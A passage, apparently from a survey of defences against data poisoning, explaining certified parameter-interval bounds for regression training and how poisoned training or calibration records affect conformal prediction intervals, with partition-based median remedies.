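The final intervals contain every model that training could have reached, so the range of their predictions limits what any permitted attack can do. The calculation usually takes less than twice as long as ordinary training, and the defender doesn't have to divide the data. But if the attacker may add arbitrary records, training has to cap each record's gradient, because otherwise one record could cause an unlimited update.

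The intervals are often much wider than the true range. For example, in a model with one weight, an average squared input of 1 and a learning rate of 0.02, each step of training on the squared error moves the weight 4% closer to its best value. An early disturbance then fades to less than 2% of its size after 100 steps. The interval method combines the lowest weight with the update for the highest weight, and vice versa, so the interval from an early disturbance grows by 4% at each step, to about 50 times its original width after 100 steps.

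Sosnin and colleagues acknowledge that no real attack could achieve the worst case for every weight at once. They say useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual.

One of their regression tests used a network with 50 hidden units to predict household electricity use. The bound on the test MSE loosened as training continued, and with more poisoned records, larger permitted changes and bigger networks. Larger batches tightened it because a fixed number of poisoned records then made up a smaller share of each batch. When they compared network and training settings, they let the attacker alter 100 records in each batch of 10,000, changing each input by at most 0.01 and leaving the output unchanged. An attack like Flip would fall outside these limits.

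In a second test, they adapted a steering model to a video with difficult lighting, assuming that an attacker might have altered some of the recorded steering angles. The new video made the model more accurate, but the guaranteed error grew with the number of altered angles. How fast it grew depended strongly on the size of the permitted change.

They compared the two approaches directly only in classification, using handwritten digits with false labels. Their method did not beat the partitioning method at any number of false labels, but partitioning required 3,000 models.

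More recent work aims for tighter bounds. In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) use mixed-integer programming, which searches over combinations of whole-number and continuous variables. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) claims the first general method for ordinary training that is both sound, meaning it never certifies a false guarantee, and complete, meaning it finds every true one. Exact bounds take a lot of computation, since even the range of a single record's gradient is NP-hard to compute in general.

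The 2025 paper suggests combining parameter bounds with partitioning. This could fill a gap in the median method, because Hammoudeh and Lowd knew of no efficient general way to calculate how many additions and deletions a single model can withstand. But in a part with ten records, each record is a tenth of the data, so the bounds would probably be loose.

### Prediction intervals

Some users need a range that probably contains the true value rather than a single prediction. Conformal prediction can produce one from any model. The defender sets aside some records for calibration, measures the model's errors on them and uses a high quantile of these errors as the margin around each new prediction. With 99 calibration records and a target of 90%, the margin is the 90th smallest error. If the calibration records and the new cases come from the same source, the range contains the true value at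 least 90% of the time on average.

Poisoning only the training data does not break this guarantee. A distorted model makes larger errors on clean calibration records, so the intervals become wider. But the guaranteed 90% is an average over all cases, so an attack that targets 1% of cases could make most of their intervals wrong.

False calibration records can do more damage. If the attacker adds 11 records to the 99, the margin becomes the 100th smallest of 110 errors. If all 11 have enormous errors, one of them sets the margin and the interval is uselessly wide. If they all have zero error, the margin is the 89th smallest honest error, and coverage falls only from 90% to 89%. *Efficient Conformal Prediction for Regression Models under Label Noise* (2025) finds that noisy calibration outputs also make the intervals much too wide, even without an attacker.

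Several defences protect the calibration step. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) sets a threshold cautious enough to preserve coverage when an attacker can slightly alter the inputs of a limited number of calibration records. *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (Scholten and Günnemann, 2024) protects both training and calibration by dividing both sets of records into parts. The method outputs a set of possible classes and certifies that an attacker cannot add a class to the set or remove one. It was tested on images. The same standard would be too strict for regression, where almost any false record moves the ends of an interval slightly.

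A conformal predictor that Yang, Li and colleagues presented at a security conference in 2026 also has guarantees against poisoning. *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination* (2026), which cites their work, covers the width of prediction intervals when part of the data is contaminated.

The median method also works for intervals. Suppose the defender divides the data into eleven parts, trains and calibrates a separate model on each, and returns the interval from the median of the eleven lower ends to the median of the eleven upper ends. This combined interval misses the true value only if at least six of the eleven intervals miss it on the same side. If each of the eleven misses 5% of the time, the combined interval misses at most 11 × 5%/6, or 9.2%, of the time.

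Three false records can spoil at most three of the intervals. The final interval then misses only if at least three of the original eleven would have missed on the same side, which happens in at most 18% of cases (11 × 5%/3). Coverage therefore stays above 81% on average, wherever the attacker places the three records. As with single predictions, each model gets only one eleventh of the data, and it must now set some of that aside for calibration.
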